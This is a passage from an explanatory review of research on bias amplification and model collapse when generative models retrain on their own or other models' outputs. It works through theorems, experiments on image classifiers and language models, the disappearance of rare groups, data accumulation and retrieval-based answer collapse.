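The human labels shrink the gap in proportion to its size, while the model labels widen it by a fixed amount. The two effects cancel when m · b = k · δ, or b = (k/m) · δ. A gap that starts at zero can approach this level but can't cross it. The next model may add one more δ to the gap in its data, so its own gap is at most (k/m) · δ + δ.

The formula no longer includes the number of rounds. With 100 human and 400 model labels per round, the multiplier is 5, so a method with an error of one percentage point can drift by at most five points, however many rounds it runs. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the multiplier is 2. With no human labels, m is zero and the drift has no limit.

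For the model that always picks the likelier label, the bound is too loose to be useful. The model answers "nurse" every time when the data are two thirds "nurse", so its error is at least 33.3 points. The bound is five times the error, or about 167 points or more, but a share that starts at 67 per cent can't rise by more than 33. The bound would rule out some upward drift only if δ were below about 6.7 points. The data here still settle, at 93.3 per cent, so a loose bound doesn't prove that the loop will run away. The theorem can't be used to predict that result, though. The predictions are as skewed as they can be from the first model onwards, and the dataset slowly shifts towards them.

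Image classifiers often don't behave this badly, even though most of them output the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal called distributional generalisation. It concerns classifiers that have fitted their training data almost perfectly, including the labels that look arbitrary. If a third of the ambiguous photographs are labelled "doctor", such a classifier has memorised which ones, and it tends to give a new photograph the label of the memorised ones it most resembles. Over many ambiguous photographs, it labels about a third "doctor", as if it were sampling. The conjecture applies only when the classifier can reliably recognise the kind of picture that the bias statistic depends on. Experiments support it for image classifiers, but nobody had shown that it holds for language models when Taori and Hashimoto wrote.

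### Amplification in a single pass

Calibration error is closely related to something that researchers had already measured without any loop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and with who is doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, such as

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / (c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)),

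where c counts how often the two labels occur together. In the training data, 67 per cent of the people cooking were women. When the model labelled new photographs from the same source, the figure was 84 per cent.

The model learns to associate cooking with "woman", and it uses that association whenever the picture leaves the cook's gender unclear. As a rough illustration, a model that recognised the gender correctly in half the photographs and guessed "woman" in the rest would reach about 84 per cent.

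Cooking's amplification of 17 percentage points was not typical. Across the 212 activities that Zhao and colleagues kept, the average was 5 points, and only 46 per cent of the activities showed any amplification. The average was 7.2 points for activities that already leaned more than 70 per cent towards one gender. For serving, men made up 40 per cent of the people in the training data and 12 per cent in the predictions. For tuning, which was already 88 per cent male, the model predicted only men. The gender labels record which of two categories an annotator thought each person belonged to.

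### Dogs, cooks and toxic sentences

Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small pictures of animals and vehicles. They rebalanced it so that half the pictures showed dogs, started with 50,000 of them, and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The bias statistic, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs, rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both increases were well within the bound.

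The models also became more accurate as the dataset grew, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, so a company judging them by accuracy would have had reason to continue. In some variants, the loop reduced the bias. When the researchers cut training short, the first model was noticeably biased towards dogs, but when people supplied half the labels, the bias fell over time, possibly because more data made the method better calibrated.

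This test favours stability because the pictures are easy to classify and the conjecture about sampling-like behaviour was already known to hold for this kind of classifier. A generative model made the pictures, and the "human" labels came from another classifier, which was about 98.5 per cent accurate on the original CIFAR images. That doesn't matter much for testing the mathematics, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to how people label pictures.

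The imSitu experiment was much less stable. Taori and Hashimoto took the activities in which 60 to 80 per cent of the people were labelled female (70 per cent on average) and tracked how often the model predicted "female" for them. The first model, trained entirely on human labels, already did so 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when 80 per cent of new labels came from the model, and 95 per cent when half did. Predictions for activities that leaned male moved the other way, falling below 10 per cent female in a group where 31 per cent of the people were women. An average over all activities could have hidden these opposite changes.

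In the worse case, the final model was 27 points away from the human data, but 20 of those points were there before any feedback, and the loop added only seven. This also explains why more human labels made so little difference. They kept the training data closer to 70 per cent, but each new model then amplified whatever it was given. The bound was uninformative in this case because, with an initial error of 20 points, it soon passed 100 per cent.

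The paper's preprint lists 20,000 starting images for this experiment, and the published version lists 50,000. Only 20,000 fits, because imSitu has about 126,000 images, the researchers kept 25,200 for testing, and the 16 rounds used another 80,000.

The third experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Taori and Hashimoto gave it the first halves of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences with varying levels of toxicity, and had it complete them. They started with 20,000 human sentences and added 1,000 human and 4,000 machine completions in each of 13 rounds.

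They compared two ways of generating text with the model. In nucleus sampling, the model draws each next word at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. In beam search, it keeps the ten most probable partial sentences at every step and outputs the most probable complete one. Nucleus sampling is close to the sampling model in the thousand-photograph example, and beam search is close to the one that always picks the more likely label. The researchers used a separate classifier, Detoxify, to classify completions as toxic or not. Repetitive completions tended to contain many quotation marks, so they counted those as a simple measure of repetition.

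| Bias statistic | Method | Human data | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | Nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic completions | Beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | Nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion | Beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Toxicity went down under beam search because the first model was already less toxic than its training data. Its completions diluted the toxic human sentences, and later models learned from the milder mixture. The same mechanism made the imSitu predictions more female. The direction depends on which way the first model errs, and a developer can use this deliberately. Taori and Hashimoto show that if a training method reliably produces models less biased than their data, a version of the same theorem guarantees that bias will decline.

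The fall from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent is hard to interpret because RealToxicityPrompts relied on scores from Perspective API, which over-flags some dialects. *Bye Bye Perspective API* names the dataset as part of the circularity around that tool. Detoxify is a different classifier, but it learned from comment datasets with similar problems. Part of the fall could mean that the model had moved away from some people's ordinary way of writing, but the experiment didn't test this.

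After 13 rounds, beam search produced 5.7 quotation marks per completion. With an initial error of 2.4 marks, the full version of the formula, which accounts for the number of rounds, allows a little under 5. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the researchers had to estimate δ from the first model alone, whereas the definition requires the largest error for any labelling of the inputs. They also had no reason to expect beam search to be well calibrated. But the result shows that a developer who measures one model and plugs the error into the formula can get a limit that is too low. When the researchers deliberately overfitted the model to make it behave more like a sampler, the final count fell to 0.8.

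Later work suggests that sampling is safer than searching for the likeliest text, but not reliably safe. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, retrained two small models on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages, with no new human continuations after the start. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen human text better. Over nine generations, the perplexity of SmolLM2, the newer model, rose from 13.4 to 88.9 with beam search, but only to 14.8 with pure sampling. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59 even with pure sampling. Sampling reproduces what the model has learned, so it preserves the human distribution only if the model learned that distribution well.

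### Majority votes as labels

Some developers of newer models have built the likelier-label rule into training. To improve a model's reasoning without an answer key, they have it answer the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the attempts that agree with it. The model is learning from its own outputs, even though the labels are never published online.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what happens when the most common answer is wrong. Attempts that repeat the mistake are rewarded and correct ones are not, so the mistake wins the next vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities become sharply more common as questions get harder, so the method is least trustworthy where an answer key would be most useful. In the thousand-photograph example, fresh human labels stop the nurse share at 93.3 per cent, but this method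 has no such labels, so the vote can become unanimous.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a tendency to collapse of this kind, because the training rewarded consistency whether or not the answers were correct. The researchers then generated all the majority-vote labels in advance from one fixed model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained on them. Training became much more stable, and performance was about as good. The fixed labels also contained mistakes, but the model being trained could no longer add to them.

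The amount of training in each round also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly labelled speech recordings for emotion and emphasis and retrained on its own labels. In one test of the emphasis labels, fifty passes over the data per round cut their F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes per round gave the most consistent results. This is compatible with the finding that overfitting stabilised GPT-2, because the two studies measured different things. A model that memorises its training labels can keep their overall proportions steady while also memorising the wrong ones.

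### When the inputs change

The assumption that a model doesn't affect which examples turn up is less plausible for loan applications than for photographs, because applicants have an incentive to learn what gets them accepted. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) studies a loop in which applicants adjust their features to suit the current model, which then labels new applicants for the next training set. In simulations on two artificial datasets and a set of German credit records, the model accepted a growing share of applicants while the share who were actually qualified fell. This happened whether people labelled none of the new examples or as many as 30 per cent.

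A changing mix of inputs isn't always a problem. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* considers an idealised language model that learns the exact proportions of next words in every context. If some contexts become more common and others rarer, the model's predictions within each context stay the same, as long as no context disappears. Real models fall short of this ideal, particularly in contexts with few examples.

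### When human labels run short

Taori and Hashimoto acknowledged after ChatGPT's release that a constant supply of human labels is the assumption most likely to fail. They point out that the share of data labelled by models might rise quickly, and that human labelling changes as the world does.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* works out how much human data is enough when the training set keeps growing and each model fits it perfectly. A perfect fit means δ is zero, so no new bias enters. The question is then how fast fresh human data can correct a first dataset that was skewed to begin with. In each round, the remaining gap is multiplied by

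1 − (new human examples) / (size of the whole pool).

The gap eventually closes if and only if these fractions add up to infinity over all future rounds. The human share can therefore shrink, but not so fast that their sum is finite.

If the numbers of human and generated examples added each round stay constant, the gap closes, but very slowly. After t rounds it is roughly proportional to t raised to the power −r/(r + g), where r is the number of human examples added per round and g is the number of generated ones. For 100 human and 400 generated examples the exponent is −1/5, so halving the gap takes about 32 times as many rounds. Now suppose the pool starts at 1,000 examples and doubles every round while people still contribute only 100. The new human examples make up 1/20 of the pool in the first round, then 1/40, 1/80 and so on. These fractions add up to 1/10, and about 90 per cent of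 the original gap would remain permanently.

An experiment with language models shows that a steady supply of human data doesn't prevent bias from growing in the short run. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers drew 3,600 unbiased real examples in every round and mixed in biased synthetic data at a rate of 50 per cent. Over successive rounds, the model recommended higher salaries for men and lower ones for women. It also recommended fewer Arabic candidates for jobs and more Spanish ones, and its classification accuracy fell for every group, including the majority. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows bias to rise towards a limit, but a few rounds of increase can't show whether a limit exists or where it is.

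### Several models and selective users

Taori and Hashimoto's loop contains a single model, but web data now include the output of many. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments on language models, that training on other models' output can help or harm a model. The model can learn something useful that its own data lacked, but it can also pick up another model's errors.

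*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) compares groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models, each retrained for ten rounds on a share of the group's pooled output. Greater diversity improved performance in the main experiment. But all the models started as copies of one model and differed only in the data used to specialise them, and the study measured how well they predicted text, not how they described people. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of this kind looked only at small sets of models, often pairs.

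Researchers who have measured social bias in loops between models have found mixed results. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) compares how often a system correctly recognised happiness in pictures of women and of men, before and after the pictures had been through such a loop. On one dataset, the gap in women's favour shrank from 11.0 to 4.9 percentage points. On another, it grew from 1.9 to 6.5, but the success rate also fell from over 80 per cent to about half, so the larger gap may reflect damaged pictures more than gender. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) also found that replacing real training images with generated ones didn't consistently amplify bias.

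The theorem also assumes that every model label goes back into the data. In practice people choose what to post, and a doctor who notices the "nurse" tag may delete it. Such choices sometimes help, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites results in which they don't. If the choices are noisy or someone manipulates them, retraining can move the model steadily away from what users want. When several models learn from each other's output, even well-meant choices can have the opposite of their intended effect. The paper adds that people's preferences may also shift in response to what the models show them.

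Developers can select labels too. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes a face classifier that retrains on its own predictions of gender but keeps equal numbers of each, so that the more common prediction doesn't come to dominate. Because the proportions were set in advance, the loop reduced the bias. On a test set of faces of all ages, it cut the gap between the genders by 44 per cent and raised accuracy to 79.8 per cent.

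## Why rare groups disappear when models train on generated content

When a model samples its labels in proportion to its training data, as in the example of the thousand photographs, a small group can vanish from most runs even though its average share across all runs stays the same. This is part of a wider effect that researchers call model collapse, in which models that repeatedly train on earlier models' outputs lose the rare cases first and then the original distribution.

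### Two photographs in two hundred

Suppose that 1 per cent of the people in a large photograph collection use a wheelchair, and a developer trains an image generator on 200 pictures drawn from it at random. The developer can expect about two pictures of wheelchair users but may get none. Each picture has a 99 per cent chance of showing someone else, so the probability of getting none is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

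or about 13 per cent. The generator then has no wheelchair users to learn from, and neither does any later generator that trains only on its output. A real generator can sometimes combine things it learned separately, such as a person and a wheeled chair, but the result would owe nothing to any actual wheelchair user. The group can return only if someone adds outside data.

More often, the group shrinks before it disappears. There is a 27 per cent chance that the sample contains exactly one wheelchair user. A generator that reproduced that sample perfectly would show wheelchair users in only 0.5 per cent of its pictures, and the next sample of 200 would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The group can also grow by chance, but it can still shrink later, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

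If each image generator in a chain copies its training proportions perfectly and the next one trains on 200 of its pictures, a group that starts at 1 per cent, such as wheelchair users, disappears from more than half of such chains after five samples and from about 70 per cent after ten. The group's average share across all chains is still 1 per cent, because it averages more than 3 per cent in the chains where it survives. But a developer has only one chain, and the group can disappear from that chain even though the average is stable.

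A larger dataset helps, but the risk depends on the expected number of examples from the group. A group that makes up one in 10,000 people is as likely to disappear from a sample of 20,000 as the wheelchair users are from a sample of 200, because the expected number is two in both cases.

Besides chance, rare groups can disappear because a generator is too simple to represent everything in its training data. Larger samples don't correct this error. If each generator produces a group at 90 per cent of its share in the training data, ten rounds leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original share.

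*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024; preprint 2023), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, gave model collapse its name. The researchers found that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution, the rare cases at its edges, disappear. They showed the effect in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. Wyllie and colleagues summarise that the tails disappear first, and in the late stage the model blends the distinct types in the data into something close to a single average.

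### Chains of faces

Wyllie and colleagues tested what this does to groups of people, using two collections of face photographs. CelebA has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The classifiers predicted whether an annotator had called the person attractive, and the researchers compared results for men and women. FairFace has about 108,000 pictures, roughly balanced across seven race categories. The classifiers predicted gender, and the researchers compared results across races and age groups.

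The chains needed an endless supply of pictures and labels, so the team first trained models on the original data to provide them. One model generated pictures, one supplied the correct label and one or more identified the group. The team call these models oracles, meaning the experiment treats their answers as correct.

In the chain of classifiers, the first generator supplied all the pictures, and only the labels passed from one classifier to the next. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57 per cent to chance within ten generations, and the accuracy gap between groups grew by about 10 percentage points. On CelebA, the classifiers were close to chance from the start, because the first generator had produced far too many faces that counted as unattractive.

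In the chain of generators, each one trained only on pictures from the one before it. A new classifier then trained on those pictures, using labels from the previous classifier. On CelebA, accuracy fell by 15 per cent and the "minoritized" group disappeared from the generated faces.

The plotted CelebA accuracies lie roughly between 47 and 60 per cent, so the 15 per cent fall must be relative. A classifier that always answered "attractive" would be right for 51 per cent of the original photographs. The label oracle, which trained on real photographs, reached 82 per cent, so most of the loss came from the first switch to generated pictures rather than the later rounds. Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with photographs of activities had the same pattern.

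The group that disappeared was men, who make up 42 per cent of CelebA, so the experiment doesn't show a rare group vanishing. Wyllie and colleagues use "minoritized" for the group that a system treats worse, whatever its size, and they chose women as the "majoritized" group partly because the chain had converged on them. Chance can't explain the loss of men, since even in samples of 1,000 pictures it would move a 42 per cent share by only about 1.6 points per round. The likelier cause is the generators themselves, which were variational autoencoders, a fairly simple type that compresses each picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. A chain of weak generators can evidently lose a large group within ten rounds, but this is poor evidence about how quickly a modern image generator would lose a small one.

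### What the oracles can measure

To track each group, the researchers had a generator produce 1,000 pictures and used the oracles to classify them. "No men" therefore means that the gender oracle classified none of the faces as male. That oracle was 97.6 per cent accurate on CelebA photographs, but it had only two possible labels and had to assign one even to a blurred picture.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the generated images all looked something like an 8, or like every digit superimposed, after many generations. The oracle classifier still had to label each one as a low digit (0 to 4) or a high digit (5 to 9), so its labels showed a misleading sharp rise in the share of high digits.

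On FairFace, the generated faces deteriorated badly, yet the measured shares of each race and gender held steady. The classifier used to label race was right only 61.7 per cent of the time, and it was far more accurate for white faces than for any others. The steady shares are therefore weak evidence that the generator could still produce recognisable faces of every group.

Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that they also tested a worst case, since all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. Mixing in 50 per cent original data slowed the deterioration greatly. They also tried a sampling method designed to keep the groups balanced.

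### Keeping the old data

The main reply to these results is that developers rarely throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with accumulation, where each generation's output is added to the original data.

They proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy data. Suppose there are d input variables, each generation adds T data points, and the noise in the labels has variance σ². Under replacement, the expected error after n generations, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

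σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n.

Each generation adds fresh noise to the noise it inherited, so the error grows without limit. Under accumulation, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The data from generation i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive. Their noise therefore moves the fitted line only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

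A developer might instead discard the old data but generate more each time, so that the dataset grows as fast as it would under accumulation. The terms in the sum are then 1/i rather than 1/i², so the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

| Policy | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replace, with a growing synthetic dataset | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
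| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

(Errors are multiples of the first model's error.)

Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. The researchers trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on unseen stories rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The comparison between the policies is still valid, but the original data were probably less varied than human writing.

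Accumulation is also closer to what developers do. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found that developers reuse old data and add newly collected web text. They think the most realistic policy is to keep all the data and train on a fixed-size sample of it, because computing power is limited.

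Later theory has mostly upheld the distinction between replacing real data with synthetic data and accumulating both. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of variety as provably inevitable under full replacement, and accumulation as stable in the long run. But according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone.

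Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested how much synthetic data it takes to reduce the quality and variety of a model's output. Over 20 generations, they added model-written posts and new human ones to a pool, and trained each new model on a sample of 4,000 posts. With tweets, quality and variety barely changed when one new post in sixteen was synthetic. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, then levelled off. Both quality and variety fell considerably with one collection of Reddit posts but only slightly with another, so a proportion that is safe for one kind of text may not be safe for another.

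### Whether a bounded average protects a small group

Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists five definitions, including any increase in average error, the blurring of distinct types, and the disappearance of rare data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing, and they show that accumulating data instead of replacing it prevents this. A model whose error stops growing can still perform poorly for a small group.

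If a group makes up 1 per cent of the test data and starts with the same error as everyone else, a tenfold rise in its error raises the average by only 9 per cent, provided the error for everyone else stays the same. A limit of 1.64 times the original average would allow the group's error to rise 65-fold. A bound on the average can't rule out such an uneven result, though the theorem doesn't predict one.

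The same sum of squares also determines how much a group's share of the data varies. If the 200 photographs from the earlier example stay in the pool, and each round adds 200 generated pictures in the pool's current proportions, the standard deviation of a group's share (how far chance typically moves it) stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. For a group that starts at 50 per cent, the limit is about 4.5 percentage points, less than a tenth of its size. For the wheelchair users it is 0.9 points, nearly their whole share. Most of that variation comes from chance in the first sample, which accumulation preserves. Any picture of a wheelchair user in that sample stays in the pool forever, but keeping the old data doesn't help if the sample contained none.

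Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their own chain of variational autoencoders on CelebA. Under replacement, the faces eventually all looked alike. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Error also kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The observation about glasses comes from looking at sample pictures rather than counting, but it is what one would expect if accumulation protects common features better than rare ones.

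The number of items in a rare category can stay high even as its most typical members become scarcer. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, call these typical members the category's core. They trained chains of image generators on photographs of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of its original level. The researchers had added random disturbances to the generated images before reusing them, which made the real bags less typical and caused the classifier to label some other items as bags.

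Fresh real data didn't fully prevent this. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, each model trained on 128 points, of which 40 were fresh and real. The rare type made up 5 per cent of the real distribution, so the 40 fresh points contain no rare example in about 13 per cent of rounds. After six rounds, the core had lost more than half its original share in 26 per cent of chains when the researchers disturbed every generated point moderately, and in 52 per cent when they disturbed a quarter of the points more strongly. Commercial training sets are far larger than 128 examples, but some groups within them have very few.

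Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that model collapse will fall hardest on communities with little data of their own. Generated text can more easily swamp a small body of real text, real data are expensive to collect, and filters may discard authentic but unusual language. This prediction is based on known mechanisms, not measurement, but auditors could validate less than half of the Yiddish corpus, which supports the premise.

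The relevant human share may therefore be the share within a group's own data, not the share in the whole corpus. Kovač and colleagues found that when a model trained on several kinds of website, its output for one kind depended mostly on the human data from that kind. If languages behave the same way, a large amount of human-written English does little to protect a model's Yiddish.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

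When there are several models, a group that one has lost can return through another's output. If four developers each drew a separate sample of 200 photographs, the chance that all four samples missed the wheelchair users would be 0.134⁴, or about 0.03 per cent.

However, developers' samples aren't independent. Vu and colleagues show that many well-known language models trained on overlapping sources, above all Common Crawl and Wikipedia. A group missing from those sources is missing from all the models at once. In their framework, each developer starts with some shared public data and some private data, then retrains on a mixture that includes every model's output. The models learn from each other this way, but their performance on shared tasks also becomes more alike. A developer with good private data on a small group could therefore help everyone else's models for a while, but as the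 models converge, they have fewer differences left to learn from.

### Outputs that people choose

People who generate several pictures tend to publish the one they like, so the next model trains on pictures that people preferred. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that retraining on such choices gradually optimises the model for those preferences, even though nobody set out to do so. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* says the risk in their result is that bias is amplified, and that real data stabilises the process.

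A mild preference is enough to remove a group. Suppose a generator offers pictures in pairs and people publish one from each pair. When a pair contains one picture of a common type and one of a rare type, they choose the common type 60 per cent of the time. If the rare type has share s before the choice, its share afterwards is

s² + 2s(1 − s) · 0.4 = 0.8s + 0.2s².

Selection that favours the common type can shrink a rare type from 10 per cent of the data to 8.2 per cent after one round and about 1.2 per cent after ten. This happens even with unlimited samples and a perfect generator, so a larger dataset wouldn't help. If half the data in each round is new and real, the rare type settles at about 8.5 per cent. If selection instead favoured the rare type, with a 60 per cent preference for it, that type would grow.

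*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, in which simulated users liked aeroplanes best. The models produced more and more aeroplanes. Adding real data moved the mix of classes back towards the original, but a limited amount wasn't enough when someone deliberately manipulated the users' choices.

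### Collapse without retraining

A chatbot's answers can narrow even if nobody retrains the model. Many chatbots search the web and answer from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If people publish the answers as articles, later searches can find them. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both work at Graphite, the firm that also tracks the AI share of new articles.

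In each round, a model used a set of web pages to answer the same question ten times. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which became possible sources for the next round. The researchers used three designs. After each round, the first replaced every source and the second replaced one. In the third, which they consider the most realistic, new articles joined the original pages in a pool, and a search tool chose among them.

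For questions that compare named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, the answers counted as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. For more general questions, the answers in every pair checked had to be paraphrases of each other. By this standard, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, or 79.6 per cent, ended in collapse, while only about 8 per cent met the standard in the first round. In control runs without the model's own articles, the answers varied but didn't collapse.

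Even when the model's own work replaced only one source, the answers to 22.8 per cent of the comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, compared with 28.7 per cent when it replaced all of them. The models cited their own articles at a rate of 38.9 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for AI-written web pages and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones, partly because the self-written articles answered the question more directly. Among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the gap was smaller but still large, at 38.2 to 13.3 per cent.

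Names that appeared in few of the first ten answers dropped out most often, but even those that appeared in all ten disappeared 7 to 10 per cent of the time. Luck played a large part. Nine runs of the same question about the best streamers on Twitch, a live-video site, ended with different lists. In one run, a streamer who had appeared in half the original answers ended up in all of them, while another disappeared despite having appeared often at first. Druck and Smith didn't ask about social groups, but a woman mathematician whom a chatbot mentions in one answer out of ten would face much the same risk of dropping out as a little-known streamer.

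The simulations probably overstate the speed of the process, because they added no new human-written articles. They also don't establish that real chatbots are collapsing. In June 2026, a detector classified 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions as at least partly AI-generated, but Druck and Smith couldn't tell which of them came from ChatGPT's own answers. This kind of collapse should be easier to reverse than the kind caused by retraining, because the model itself hasn't changed. Removing the AI-generated articles from its search results should restore the variety, unless a developer has already trained a new model on them.

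## Whether stereotypes grow from one generation of models to the next

A group can keep its full share of the training data while descriptions of it become more stereotyped. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that feedback already makes biases compound from one model to the next, but it is a commentary and reports no retraining experiments of its own. Researchers who have retrained models on AI outputs found that stereotypes sometimes grow, sometimes shrink and sometimes stabilize. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they set up the loop and what they measured.

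### Biographies from a small model

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* is about gender and jobs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a collection that records each person's profession and gender (male or female). The researchers then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds.

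To measure bias, the researchers had the model read real biographies and choose between the person's profession and a fixed alternative, such as "physician" for a nurse. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession c is

g(c) = (share of men in c labelled correctly) − (share of women in c labelled correctly).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of male attorneys and 70 per cent of female ones, the gap for attorneys is 20 points. The researchers combined the 28 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

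G = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₂₈²) / 28].

Squaring stops gaps in men's favour from cancelling gaps in women's favour, but it also lets a few large gaps dominate the total.

The researchers generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the text was human-written. In few-shot generation, it received three human biographies as examples and wrote a whole new one. Each round of training started either from the previous round's model or from the same initial model.

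| Training text and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |
| Seeded, continued | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot, continued | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

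(Equal-opportunity gap G, in percentage points.)

The human-only run is the most useful comparison because it shows the effect of extra training without synthetic text. Its gap stayed between 11 and 13 points. All four synthetic runs had a larger gap in every round where they can be compared with it, so the synthetic text very probably made this bias worse.

The increase came from only a few professions, however. In the seeded, continued run, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise in the sum of squares. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in men's favour, and the gap for nurses from 8.8 to 42.8 points in women's favour. The alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal" and the alternative to "nurse" was "physician", so both changes fit the familiar stereotype that men have the more senior job.

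The fall in bias in the few-shot, continued run is harder to read as an improvement, since it may have happened largely because the model was losing the ability to tell professions apart. By round five, its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent, and it scored 24.6 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, which is about what random guessing would achieve. The gap for attorneys fell from 43.8 points in round two to 0.2 in round five, but a model that misclassified every attorney as a paralegal would also have a gap of zero.

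### Whether fairness fails first

The paper's main claim is that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this. The gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the four synthetic runs, while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. The human-only gap moved by as much as 1.3 points between rounds, so the rise exceeds ordinary fluctuation, though not by much.

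The later rounds are weaker evidence because the researchers' chosen signs of collapse don't work well here. One was perplexity, where lower is better. In the seeded, continued run it fell from 16.07 to 10.55, an apparent improvement, but the researchers computed it on each round's own training data, and a model easily predicts text like its own. Perplexity also fell, to 12.01, in the human-only run, where the model saw the same biographies repeatedly, so a fall doesn't show whether a model is collapsing. When Drayson and colleagues measured perplexity on unseen human text instead, it rose.

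Most of the drop in MMLU scores also occurred without synthetic text. In the seeded, continued run, the score fell from 42.14 to 33.8 after four rounds and to 32.08 after five. Four extra rounds of training on purely human biographies lowered the score to 34.6, about nine tenths of the loss seen after four rounds in the seeded run. Training repeatedly on nothing but short biographies probably made the model forget other things.

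The model also predicted biographies of one gender better than those of the other. This gap widened from 0.093 to 0.106 in the seeded, continued run, but it reached 0.103 in the human-only run, so the widening is almost no evidence against synthetic text.

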